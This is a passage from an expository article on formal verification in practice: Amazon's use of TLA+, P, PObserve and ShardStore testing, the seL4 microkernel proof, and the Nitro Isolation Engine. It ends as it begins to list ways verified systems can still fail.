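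Newcombe presented the method to other engineers under the title "Debugging Designs" and described it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". He and his colleagues at first avoided the words "formal" and "proof" because many engineers associated them with impractical methods. A team working on S3 asked for help straight away. It had considered writing its own Java program to try every possible execution of a new network algorithm. Instead, Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification in a couple of weeks using PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary programming and is translated into TLA+ by a tool. TLC found two subtle bugs, confirmed her fixes, and then showed that some of the optimisations she was considering would have introduced new bugs.

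Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, started with an S3 algorithm with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that was found only after months of testing. He learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in two weeks, and TLC exposed the bug in seconds. The team's proposed fix had already passed review, but when Munteanu added it to the model, TLC found another way to reach the same failure. The team then proposed a stronger fix, which passed.

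Newcombe and colleagues list specifications for six components:

| System | Component | Lines, without comments | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs, some with traces of 35 steps |
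| EBS, which provides virtual disks | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure that works without locks | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug, and a check of an aggressive optimisation |

All six together come to about 3,000 lines, compared with 115,000 lines of B on Line 14. The liveness bug was missed because nobody had set TLC to check liveness for that component, so the clean result covered only safety.

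By the time of the revised 2015 article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, engineers had applied TLA+ to ten large systems, and seven teams were using it. The article reports that engineers at every level learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends. Managers had begun to set aside time for it in annual planning.

The engineers say they are sure they would not have found some of these bugs by other means, but nobody ran a comparison. Munteanu's case comes closest to one, because testing had taken months to expose the same bug that TLC found in seconds. But Munteanu already knew there was a bug, so he knew which part to model and what kind of failure to look for. This is less of a problem in another case, where Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff independently wrote specifications of the same new algorithm in quite different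 styles, and both exposed the same critical bug.

### What a clean result covers

When TLC finds no errors, the result applies only to a model of the size checked. For example, the weaker property that the processes lose at most one increment holds in all 13 states of the two-process counter model. It fails with three processes, because all three can read 0 and leave the counter at 1.

The computation needed to check a model grows quickly with the model's size. Three processes can interleave their reads and writes in 90 orders, four in 2,520, and ten in more than two million billion. TLC reduces the work by merging orders that lead to the same state, but the number of states also grows fast, so engineers have to stop at a size they trust. A proof can cover every size. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write formal models, lists a proof system among the tools for TLA+, but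 TLC found the bugs that Amazon reported.

A model also has to include the system's environment, so Amazon's engineers specify the effects of network errors and repairs, disk errors, crashes and restarts, the loss of whole data centres, and actions by human operators. TLC then combines these events with the system's normal operation in every possible order. The engineers also write down their assumptions, for example that a communication channel delivers messages as long as it has not failed. TLC never tries an event that the model leaves out, and the engineers say that choosing what to include is a skill that takes "thoughtful practice".

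The method did not cover some failures, such as the collapse in performance that can follow when overloaded servers make clients retry their requests. A model also can't prevent an outage if it is written afterward. An outsider wrote *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), for example, after the AWS outage of October 2025.

### From the design to the running code

Newcombe and his colleagues admitted to other engineers that they did not know whether the code implemented the verified design. They wanted to generate the code from the specification, or check the code against it, but knew of no tool that could do this for systems as large as Amazon's.

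They argued that the check was still worthwhile because if the design is wrong, the code is almost certainly wrong too. A coding error is very unlikely to cancel out a design error. Modelling also helps engineers find strong invariants, parts of which they can build into the program as *assertions*, conditions that the code tests while it runs. In the example of the counter, a process could assert, just before it writes, that the counter still equals its private copy. The assertion would fail when B was about to overwrite A's work. However, if the test and the write were separate steps, another process could still write between them.

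The gap between the model and the code tends to widen, because the team keeps changing the code and may never return to the model. In *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) describe a typical case in which an engineer with a hard problem learns TLA+, writes a model, repairs the design and "moves on". They call TLA+ weak at preventing this drift and at checking whether code conforms to a model.

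### P and the change to S3's consistency

AWS has developed a language called P since 2019, partly because of the difficulty of TLA+. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that as formal methods spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The 2015 article was much more positive. But the early users were volunteers, many with an urgent problem, and Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche themselves put "survival bias?" next to their point about quick learning. Two to three weeks to learn TLA+ is therefore probably a fair figure for people who chose to learn it and kept going, but too low for engineers in general.

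In P, an engineer describes a system as a set of *state machines* that send each other messages. Each machine is in one of a few named states, and it responds to a message by taking some action and perhaps changing state. Many of Amazon's developers already think of their services this way. P's *Case Studies* traces the language to Microsoft, where the Windows 8 USB driver team used it. As with TLA+, a tool explores the possible orders of events and reports any that violate the specification.

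Amazon's best-known use of P concerned S3's consistency. Until December 2020, S3 was *eventually consistent*, so a customer who replaced an object and read it straight afterwards could, on rare occasions, get the old version. Customers who ran large data analyses had to build their own systems to detect this. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, explains the cause in *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (All Things Distributed, 2021). S3 kept information about each object in a cache, a fast temporary store, and a write could go through one part of the cache while a read went to another.

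The engineers wanted *strong consistency*, under which every read after a completed write returns the new version, and they wanted it without slowing the service down. They added a component that Vogels calls a witness, which receives a notice whenever an object changes. Before answering a read, the cache uses the witness to check whether its copy is current. If it is, the cache returns it, and otherwise the system fetches the information from permanent storage.

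The order of events matters here as much as it does for the counter. If S3 confirmed a write to the customer before the witness had received its notice, a read arriving in between would return the old copy, because nothing would yet mark it as out of date. Similar questions arise when two customers write the same object at once, or when a witness fails and another replaces it. Brooker and Desai report that modelling the protocols in P removed several design bugs early and let the S3 team adopt risky optimisations. Vogels adds that the team also wrote proofs of the cache algorithm, ran integration tests, and model-checked some of the running code. The verification was more work than the implementation.

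### Checking what the services actually did

Service teams at Amazon objected to P, as engineers had to TLA+, because it checked only the design and customers use the implementation. In 2023 the P team responded with PObserve, a tool that checks the logs of a running system against its P specification.

According to P's documentation, PObserve checks the logs that a service already writes during tests or in production. Engineers supply a program that turns the log entries into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines into one stream and passes them to the specifications, which check whether the sequence is allowed. For the counter, logs showing that A read 0, B read 0, A wrote 1 and B wrote 1 would reveal the lost increment, even if the design document rules it out.

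This checks the real code, but only the executions that took place and the events that the logs record. In production, it can find a violation only after it has happened. Sorting events by time can also introduce errors because clocks on different machines can disagree, and a misplaced event could hide a violation or create a false one. Still, the engineer no longer needs a separate argument that the code matches the design in these executions.

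Engineers can also check code against a TLA+ specification. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of the case for formal verification, describes how engineers did this for the C++ code of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a system for shared, tamper-resistant services. The check runs automatically as the code changes, and it found six subtle bugs before release.

### ShardStore: a simple program as the specification

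Amazon's engineers wrote the specification for ShardStore in Rust, the same language as its code. ShardStore runs on S3's storage machines and keeps pieces of customers' objects on disk. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues considered a full proof impractical because the system had more than 40,000 lines of code and changed frequently (*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, 2021).

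They wrote a *reference model* for each component, a much simpler program that should behave the same way. ShardStore's index, for example, records where each piece of data is stored. The real index uses an elaborate structure on disk that must survive crashes, while its reference model is an ordinary table in memory. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% as many as the implementation. ShardStore's developers also use the models as stand-ins for the real components in everyday tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date.

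The team then used *property-based testing*, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks that a stated condition holds for each. Here an input is a sequence of operations such as storing a value, fetching it, cleaning up the disk and restarting. The tool applies each operation to both ShardStore and the reference model and compares the answers and the stored data. This tests, on samples, whether ShardStore refines the reference model, the same relation that engineers proved on Line 14. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before each deployment.

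Random choice alone would leave much of the code untested. A fetch with a random key would almost never find anything the test had stored, so the team made the tool favour keys from earlier in the sequence. When a sequence fails, the tool removes operations and shrinks the data for as long as the failure persists. In one case it cut a sequence of 61 operations, with nine crashes and 226 KiB of written data, to six operations, one crash and two bytes.

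These tests run one operation at a time. For simultaneous operations, the team used a model checker that runs the Rust code itself in every possible order. This works only for small pieces, so for larger tests another tool tries randomly chosen orders. One bug the model checker found resembles the lost increment. A maintenance task wrote new index data to disk, but before it recorded the data's location, a clean-up task scanned that part of the disk, found that nothing referred to the data, and discarded it. The maintenance task then recorded a location that no longer held anything. To fix this, the team made the maintenance task lock that part of the disk until it has recorded the location.

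Bornholt and colleagues list 16 issues that the checks kept out of production. By their descriptions, two of these were faults in the reference models, so the specification needed debugging along with the code. The tests also missed a bug in the code that runs when data is missing from a cache, because the test configuration made the cache so large that this almost never happened. A person caught the bug in code review, and the tests found it once the team reduced the cache size. The team did not check crashes during simultaneous operations because nobody had an effective automated way to do so.

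Two specialists worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three months, and the models and checks together grew to about a fifth the size of the implementation. Bornholt and colleagues compare this with published verification projects in which the proofs and specifications were three to ten times the size of the code. By 2021, ShardStore's ordinary developers, none of whom had a background in formal methods, had made the most recent edits to 18% of the models and checks.

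When random testing finds a failing sequence, anyone can replay it and see the same failure. A passing run is less conclusive because another run with different sequences might still fail. Bornholt and colleagues say that success means only that the checks found no bug. Everyone who uses TLC to check the same finite model gets the same result, but that result covers only the design.

### Using models to make systems faster

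Engineers at Amazon also use models to decide whether they can safely remove a precaution. Committing a transaction in Aurora, one of Amazon's databases, sometimes involves several machines, which must exchange messages before the result is final. Brooker and Desai report that by modelling this protocol in P and TLA+, the team found how to cut the exchange from two network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property. A round trip is a message and its reply, so a commit now waits for three messages in a row instead of four.

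Such savings help to explain why Amazon kept using models even though no regulator demanded proofs. Its engineers compare a specification with a spreadsheet, in which someone can change a figure and see what follows. After DynamoDB launched, for example, Rath used his existing specification to design a feature that moves data between data centres, and TLC found a subtle bug in the first version. Other teams narrowed locks or relaxed the required order of messages, and they say they would not have dared to make these changes without checking them.

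Amazon writes proofs about code only for a few critical components, including its access-rule language Cedar and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines.

### TLA+ and P at Amazon in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche searched Amazon's code and found more than 100 TLA+ models, but they called the use of TLA+ there "still grassroots and ad hoc". In *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) listed Aurora, DynamoDB, EBS and Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, among the services where engineers continued to use it. He also named the gap between code and model as a problem for the future.

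P seems to have become more widely used at AWS since then. Brooker and Desai name teams in storage, databases and computing that use it, including those behind S3, EBS, DynamoDB and Aurora. Andrew Helwer wrote on the TLA+ mailing list (*Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, 2025) that Amazon seemed to have largely shifted from TLA+ to P, and that Ankush Desai, who had championed P there, had recently left the company. Helwer was giving an outsider's impression, and Brooker and Desai's Aurora example shows that some teams used both languages. In March 2026 the P project's pages still described P as a strategic open-source project of AWS, but they were quoting the 2025 article.

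Engineers at Amazon were therefore still using both TLA+ and P in 2025, and probably chose P more often for new models. None of these accounts includes the number of teams using each language, and there is little public evidence about 2026.

### Evidence from inside the company

Nearly all the evidence about formal methods at Amazon comes from Amazon's own engineers. *Software is infrastructure* is an outside review, but its figures on TLA+ at AWS come from the engineers' account. Lamport explains in *Industrial Use of TLA+* that companies seldom discuss their engineering and that their specifications are almost always proprietary, so outsiders usually can't rerun the checks. Amazon's engineers also had reason to write about successes. Apart from the missed liveness bug, they give few details of design errors that got past a model, and no total.

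Lamport has collected similar reports from other companies. When Jason Gustafson modelled the replication protocol of Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, he found four cases that could have led to data loss. His first attempted fix contained a subtle bug, as did the reviewed fix at S3. Microsoft engineers report that TLC found a safety violation in a data structure that had passed careful review and days of stress testing. They had written the model only to practise PlusCal.

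These reports also come from people who liked the tool, and most concern bugs that an engineer fixed before they did any harm, so it is hard to know whether the bugs would ever have mattered. One exception is a bug in the search engine Elasticsearch, which David Turner found by modelling part of the system in TLA+ before any user had reported it. The developers fixed it in the next version. Later, a user still running an older version reported a strange fault whose cause exactly matched the bug.

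## seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine: proving that code meets its specification

Amazon's engineers could use TLA+ to check a design, but not to check whether the running code followed it. Two years before they began using TLA+, researchers at NICTA had proved the *functional correctness* of one program, the seL4 microkernel. This means that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification does not allow.

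The proof assistant Isabelle lets people write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and it then treats the unproved statement as true so that they can carry on elsewhere. The seL4 team finished its proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", according to *seL4 News* from the seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel. Anyone with the files can search them for that word, run the checker and get the same answer about whether the proof is complete.

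### What a microkernel does

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can corrupt every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, applies the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of bugs.

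A microkernel keeps only the functions that need these privileges and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It provides threads, which are the running activities of programs, and address spaces, which determine what memory each program can reach. It also passes messages between programs. File systems and device drivers run outside the kernel, so if an attacker takes over a network driver, the kernel still prevents that driver from reaching other programs' memory.

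A program can act on something only if it holds a *capability* for it, a token that the kernel stores and no program can forge. One capability might let a program send messages to a particular server, and another might let it read a particular page of memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, count six system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the kernel. Five of them require a capability, and the sixth just gives up the processor. Programs also hold capabilities for free memory. To create a thread, a program gives the kernel some of its own memory for the kernel's records, so it can't use up other programs' memory.

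### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail, all of them in the language of Isabelle/HOL.

| Description | What it adds | Size in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The effect of each operation, in terms of sets, lists and trees | 4,900 lines |
| Executable specification | Particular algorithms and data structures | 13,000 lines, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
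| C code | The layout of data in memory, and optimisations | 8,700 lines of C, which became 15,000 lines in Isabelle |

The middle level was a compromise between kernel developers, who like to start from the hardware, and people who write proofs, who prefer to start from a simple model. Haskell, a programming language in which functions resemble mathematical ones, suited both. Developers linked the Haskell version to a hardware simulator and ran real programs on it to test the kernel's interface before writing the C code. They could not ship this version because Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than the kernel and occasionally pauses to reclaim memory. They rewrote it in C by hand, which took about two person-months.

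An error in the tool that translated Haskell into Isabelle would not have affected the result, because the proof compares the C code with the generated text, not with the Haskell program. An error in the translation of C would have been serious, because the proof would then be about a different program from the one running on the machine. The team therefore defined the meaning of C in detail, down to the bytes in memory. It also barred developers from using some features of C, such as jumping with *goto* or taking the address of a local variable. For every use of a pointer (a variable holding a memory address), the C translator generates an obligation to prove that the address is valid.

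Klein and colleagues then proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

### Forward simulation, step by step

Refinement is a claim about everything the kernel might ever do, including histories of unlimited length. *Forward simulation* reduces it to a claim about single steps. Write σ for a state of the abstract system and *s* for a state of the detailed one. People choose a relation *R* that holds between σ and *s* when the two represent the same situation, and then prove three things:

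> (1) For every starting state *s* of the detailed system, there is a starting state σ of the abstract system such that *R*(σ, *s*).
> (2) If *R*(σ, *s*) and the detailed system can step from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ such that *R*(σ′, *s*′).
> (3) If *R*(σ, *s*), user programs can observe exactly the same things in σ and *s*.

For any history of the detailed system, condition (1) provides a matching abstract starting state and condition (2) extends the match one step at a time. Condition (3) ensures that users see the same thing in both systems throughout, so the abstract specification allows whatever the detailed system did. Line 14's engineers proved a requirement like condition (2) for each operation in B. In seL4, a step can be a complete system call, an interrupt or something a user program does by itself. The model lets user programs make any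 change to memory they can access, so the proof covers both buggy and malicious programs.

Sending a message is a simplified example. Threads 2, 3 and 4 are waiting for a message at an *endpoint*, a meeting point inside the kernel, and thread 1 tries to send one. In the abstract system, the endpoint lists the waiting threads in the order 2, 3, 4. If thread 1 holds a capability to send there, the kernel takes thread 2 off the front of the list, gives it the message and marks it as ready to run. The kernel may then run any ready thread, or none.

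In the detailed system, the list exists only as pointers. The endpoint holds the address of thread 2's record, and each record holds the addresses of the next and previous threads. To deliver the message, the kernel makes the endpoint point to thread 3, clears thread 3's pointer back to thread 2, copies the message and changes the number that represents thread 2's status. It then searches its queues in order of priority and, in this example, picks thread 2 to run.

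*R* holds if following the pointers from the endpoint gives the abstract list, every status number stands for the corresponding abstract status, and the messages agree. It holds before the call. Afterwards, the pointers lead to threads 3 and 4, the abstract list contains the same two threads, and thread 2 is ready in both systems. The abstract system could have run a different thread next, but condition (2) needs only one matching step, so the proof uses the one in which thread 2 runs. If the code had skipped the check of thread 1's capability, the detailed system could deliver a message where the abstract system never would, and the proof would fail because no abstract step would match.

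### Why the invariants took most of the work

Suppose the programmer forgets to clear thread 3's pointer back to thread 2. *R* still holds after the message, because following the pointers forward still gives 3, 4. If a program then cancels thread 3's wait, the code tries to remove thread 3 from the list by making the previous thread point to the next one. It follows the leftover pointer and changes thread 2's record, while the endpoint still points to thread 3. The abstract list now contains only thread 4, but the real list still starts with thread 3, so the next message goes to a thread that is not waiting for it.

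The proof that cancelling works therefore needs the invariant that every backward pointer matches a forward pointer. All other operations must preserve this invariant, even those unrelated to messages, because a mistaken write through a pointer anywhere in the kernel could damage the list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. Proving them took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and comparing the two specifications took the rest. The team proved none of the invariants on the C code, where such reasoning is slower.

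Some invariants are simple, such as the rule that no kernel object sits at address 0, and a programming language with strict types would guarantee some of them automatically. Most of the effort went into the ones that reflect how this particular kernel works. Deletion is the main example. When a program wants to reuse a block of memory, the kernel must be sure that nothing still refers to the objects in it. Searching the whole memory would be far too slow. Instead seL4 keeps a tree of which capability came from which, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any descendants. Three invariants, slightly simplified here, make this quick check sufficient:

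1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability for an object inside a block descends from the capability for that block.
3. If object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* contains a reference that leads back to *x*.

If the block's capability has no descendants, then by (2) there is no capability for any object in the block. By (1), those objects contain no references. By (3), nothing refers to them, because otherwise they would contain a reference back. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. Deletion changes the tree and the objects, so the team also had to prove that it preserves these invariants.

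### Twenty person-years

The figures below come from the 2009 paper and the 2014 article, and the totals are estimates.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell version | 2.2 |
| Writing the abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Setting up the translation from Haskell | 0.2 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
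| General tools and libraries for such proofs | 9 |

The proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4, which is five times the effort of building the kernel. The Isabelle files, including libraries and generated proofs, ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C.

Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the total effort. The proof also led to about 300 changes in the specification, so the four person-months leave out part of the effort of getting it right, which is counted in the eight person-years of the first refinement.

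Klein and colleagues expected that the same methods, with the tools they had already built, would bring the proof of a similar new kernel down to six person-years. Their 2009 paper gave 10,000 dollars per line of code as the industry's rule of thumb for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. In 2014 they corrected this to 1,000 dollars and called the earlier figure an "embarrassing typo". Their own proof cost 362 dollars per line, about a third of the corrected figure.

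### 144 defects in code that people were already using

By the time the team began to compare the C code with the executable specification, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers were adapting it to another type of processor. This work had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, and the team also made 54 changes to the code only to make the proof easier.

The comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, because student projects are not a systematic test campaign. Still, many of the 144 were ordinary mistakes that one might expect people to notice, such as typos, misreadings of the specification and code that nobody had updated after a change. For example, the interrupt controller on the ARM chip returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for this value, but one place checked for 0. Klein and colleagues report that many such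 mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

None of the 144 defects in the C code was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with those. That refinement led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof more convenient. Typical bugs were missing checks on input from user programs, and operations that broke an invariant halfway through. Amazon's engineers found errors of this sort with TLC, with far less effort per component, but checking a design would not have found the defects in the C code.

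Proving also exposed defects in code that experts had tuned by hand. Programs on a microkernel exchange messages constantly, so the developers wrote a *fast path*, a shortcut of 287 lines for the most common kind of message. In 2009 it took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival kernel's handwritten assembly code, but the proof did not yet cover it. One engineer later verified it in about five person-months and found a few defects in rare cases. The checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles, and further optimisation reduced it to 227.

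### The record since 2009

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of tests and use. The claim covers only departures from the specification. Like the "no bug found" claim for Line 14, it comes from people with an interest in the method, but it is easier to check because the code and proofs have been public since July 2014. Since 2009, people have found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, such as the multicore version. Even in the verified versions, they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. The same community wrote all of this code, so skill alone can't explain the difference.

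According to the seL4 Foundation, release 17.0.0 in 2026 also fixed security-relevant problems in unverified versions and in code outside the scope of the proofs, including several problems that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

Outside testers have examined another verified program, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 Foundation quotes, used randomly generated C programs to look for wrong translations. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the tool could not find such errors, despite about six years of processor time spent on it.

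### The cost of change

Any later change to the kernel can invalidate part of the proof, so the team reruns the Isabelle proof checker after each change to find the parts that no longer hold. Repairing them can take days or years, and the number of lines changed is a poor predictor of how long.

| Change | Effort to build | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About a day | Two to three days |
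| A system call that combines several existing ones | A day | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replies | Under 5% of the code | About a person-year |

Reply capabilities show why. When a server receives a request, the kernel gives it a capability to answer the caller once. The kernel creates this capability while passing the message and deletes it right after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on those conditions. The team had to prove the conditions again in many new places. Where some were false, the team either proved special cases or changed the invariants, and each changed invariant had to be proved again for the whole kernel. The work took 17%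 as much effort as the original proof.

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This may be because every operation must preserve every invariant, so adding a feature requires new proofs about the old operations as well as the new ones. A kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many pairs to prove.

seL4's largest recent feature lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor, with a strict limit on how much time each can use. Carmakers, for example, need this. According to a 2022 roadmap, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, had funding only to start the feature's C proof. The seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 that Proofcraft had completed the functional correctness proof for the feature on one type of processor and would adapt the proof to another. At Amazon,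 by contrast, an engineer who changes a design can edit the model and run TLC again.

### What the team assumed in 2009, and what later proofs removed

Klein and colleagues listed what they had taken on trust:

- the C compiler, together with their own account of what C means
- 600 lines of assembly code
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which set the kernel up
- the instructions that clear the processor's caches, including its stored address translations
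- the hardware.

The team tried to remove the compiler from this list by using CompCert. The first time they did so, the verified kernel crashed because their instructions for the linker, the tool that combines the compiled pieces into one file, relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler. The mistake was easy to fix, but neither the kernel proof nor the compiler proof had covered it.

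They then checked the compiler's output instead of the compiler. A tool reads the machine code, uses a formal model of the ARM instructions to work out what each function does, and passes the comparison with the C version to automatic provers. By 2014 this worked for all the functions in the original proof when GCC applied moderate optimisation. The kernel was then typically 15 to 25% slower than at the usual setting, where the check worked for 214 of 266 functions. The check removed the need to trust the compiler and linker, but it relied on the comparison tool and the model of the processor being correct.

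The seL4 Foundation's *Verification* still lists the other assumptions, including those about assembly code, boot code, the code that operates the hardware, and the hardware itself. It also lists direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and so without the kernel's checks.

### Proofs about security

Functionally correct code could still let one program overwrite another's data if the specification allowed it. The team therefore proved that the specification itself ensures *integrity* (a program can't change anything without authorisation) and *confidentiality* (a program can't read anything without authorisation).

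For integrity, people write a policy specifying which groups of programs may affect which others. The theorem is that when the kernel acts on behalf of a program, it changes only what the policy allows that program to change. The team proved this about the abstract specification in 7.4 person-months, and refinement extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

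Confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity, because refinement does not automatically preserve it. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a variable that program 1 can read to either 0 or 1. An implementation might set it to 0 when program 2's secret is 1, and to 1 when the secret is 0. The specification allows both values, so the implementation is a valid refinement, but program 1 can work out the secret. Integrity is a property of a single run, whereas confidentiality requires that program 1 can't distinguish two runs that differ only in the secret. To prove confidentiality, the team had to remove from the abstract specification every free choice whose result a program could see. They also changed the scheduler so that it switches between isolated groups of programs on a fixed timetable, whatever the programs do. The whole effort took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of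 which went into removing the choices and repairing the earlier proofs.

Both theorems hold only if the system's configuration matches the policy. The confidentiality theorem also requires device interrupts to be off, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for new events. It does not cover information that leaks through timing.

The proofs show that every system call finishes, but not how long it takes. A separate analysis of the machine code, published in 2012, found that the kernel would respond to an interrupt within 481 microseconds on the test board. The longest delay measured on that board was 95 microseconds. Heiser reports that this analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and that researchers have recently repeated it for RISC-V, an open processor design.

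### Which versions of seL4 have proofs in 2026

Each proof applies to one version of the kernel on one type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the foundation's later announcements.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code checked against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes, with the fast path | Yes | Yes |
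| 64-bit Arm | Yes, with the fast path | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86, the type in most PCs | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

The strongest proofs therefore apply to an older type of processor, and a customer who runs seL4 on a PC gets only the proof of functional correctness. No proof yet covers the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. All the proofs apply to a single processor core, although Heiser says a multicore version is in progress. So the code they cover involves hardly any of the different orders of events that TLC explores for Amazon, where several machines or processes act at once.

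Manufacturers have still started to use the kernel. Heiser mentions military systems and an electric car that the Chinese company NIO launched in 2024. But seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser writes that most successful uses so far involved either its creators or several graduates of their university.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has now applied the kind of proof done for seL4 to a commercial product. In June 2026 it made the Nitro Isolation Engine generally available on all its virtual machines that run on Graviton5, its newest processor. Cloud customers rent *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers although several share one physical machine. The *hypervisor* divides up the physical machine, and AWS has put the part that keeps customers apart into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

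Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that every access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices goes through this program. The rest of the hypervisor has to use its small set of operations and can't reach customers' data directly. Saidi, a vice president at AWS, names four results of the verification:

1. *Confidentiality and integrity*: no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
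2. *Functional correctness*: each verified operation does what its specification describes.
3. *Absence of runtime errors*: the code never stops because of an error while it runs.
4. *Memory safety*: the code never reads or writes outside the memory meant for it.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving, count memory safety, the absence of runtime errors and termination as part of functional correctness. Their models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL. The program is written in Rust, whose rules exclude many memory errors before any proof begins.

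#### What the proofs cover so far

The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down virtual machines, power management, various minor operations, and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses. Chong and colleagues still have to extend them to the management of devices such as network cards and to the code that delivers interrupts to virtual machines.

This gap matters because an argument from invariants works only if every operation preserves them. An unproved operation that handed one customer's memory to another customer's device would undermine isolation, even if every other operation were correct. Until the proofs cover the rest, isolation on these machines also depends on ordinary testing and review of the remaining code. Saidi's announcement limits its claim in one place to "any sequence of events covered by the verification", but elsewhere it describes isolation as assured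 in all possible scenarios, which goes further than the present proofs. seL4's 2009 proof, by contrast, covered every system call.

Saidi says AWS assumes, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. seL4's 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler. AWS has gone further on security, because the seL4 proof, as first released, included no confidentiality theorem that applied to the code.

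#### Whether outsiders can check

At the launch, AWS said it planned to make the source code and the proofs available to third parties for independent inspection, but it did not say who would qualify or when. Anyone with seL4's files can run Isabelle to check the proof, whereas AWS customers had, at that point, only the company's word that Isabelle had accepted its proof. Only people to whom AWS gives access can check that the Nitro proofs are complete. Inspection would also let outsiders read the specification, which they need to do before a successful proof means much to them.

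#### Was seL4 a one-off?

The Nitro Isolation Engine is good evidence that it was not. Amazon Web Services specified a program that it sells access to, and proved properties of the code as well as the design. Like the seL4 team, it used the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant and planned for verification from the start.

However, this evidence comes from only one kind of program, since seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine are both small and exist to isolate other programs from each other. AWS still writes such proofs for only a few critical components. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their work builds on decades of academic research.

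It is harder to judge whether such proofs now take less work. The Nitro files are already larger than seL4's were in 2009, although they cover only part of the program. They also include the security properties, which seL4's team proved later, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues report how many person-years the work took, how many lines of Rust it covers or how many defects it exposed. Those figures made it possible to weigh the effort of verifying seL4 against the benefits.

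## What the checks did not cover: false assumptions, unstated properties and wrong specifications

A system can pass its check and still fail in four ways:

1. *False assumption*: an environment assumption, for example about the network, turns out to be untrue.
2. *Unstated property*: everything in the specification is right, but it leaves out something people needed.
3. *Wrong specification*: it states something other than what its writers meant.
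4. *Faulty checker*: the tool, or another part of the trusted base, reports success when it should report failure.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Rereading a specification will not reveal that the checker accepts everything, and even a perfect checker will not detect a property the specification leaves out.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

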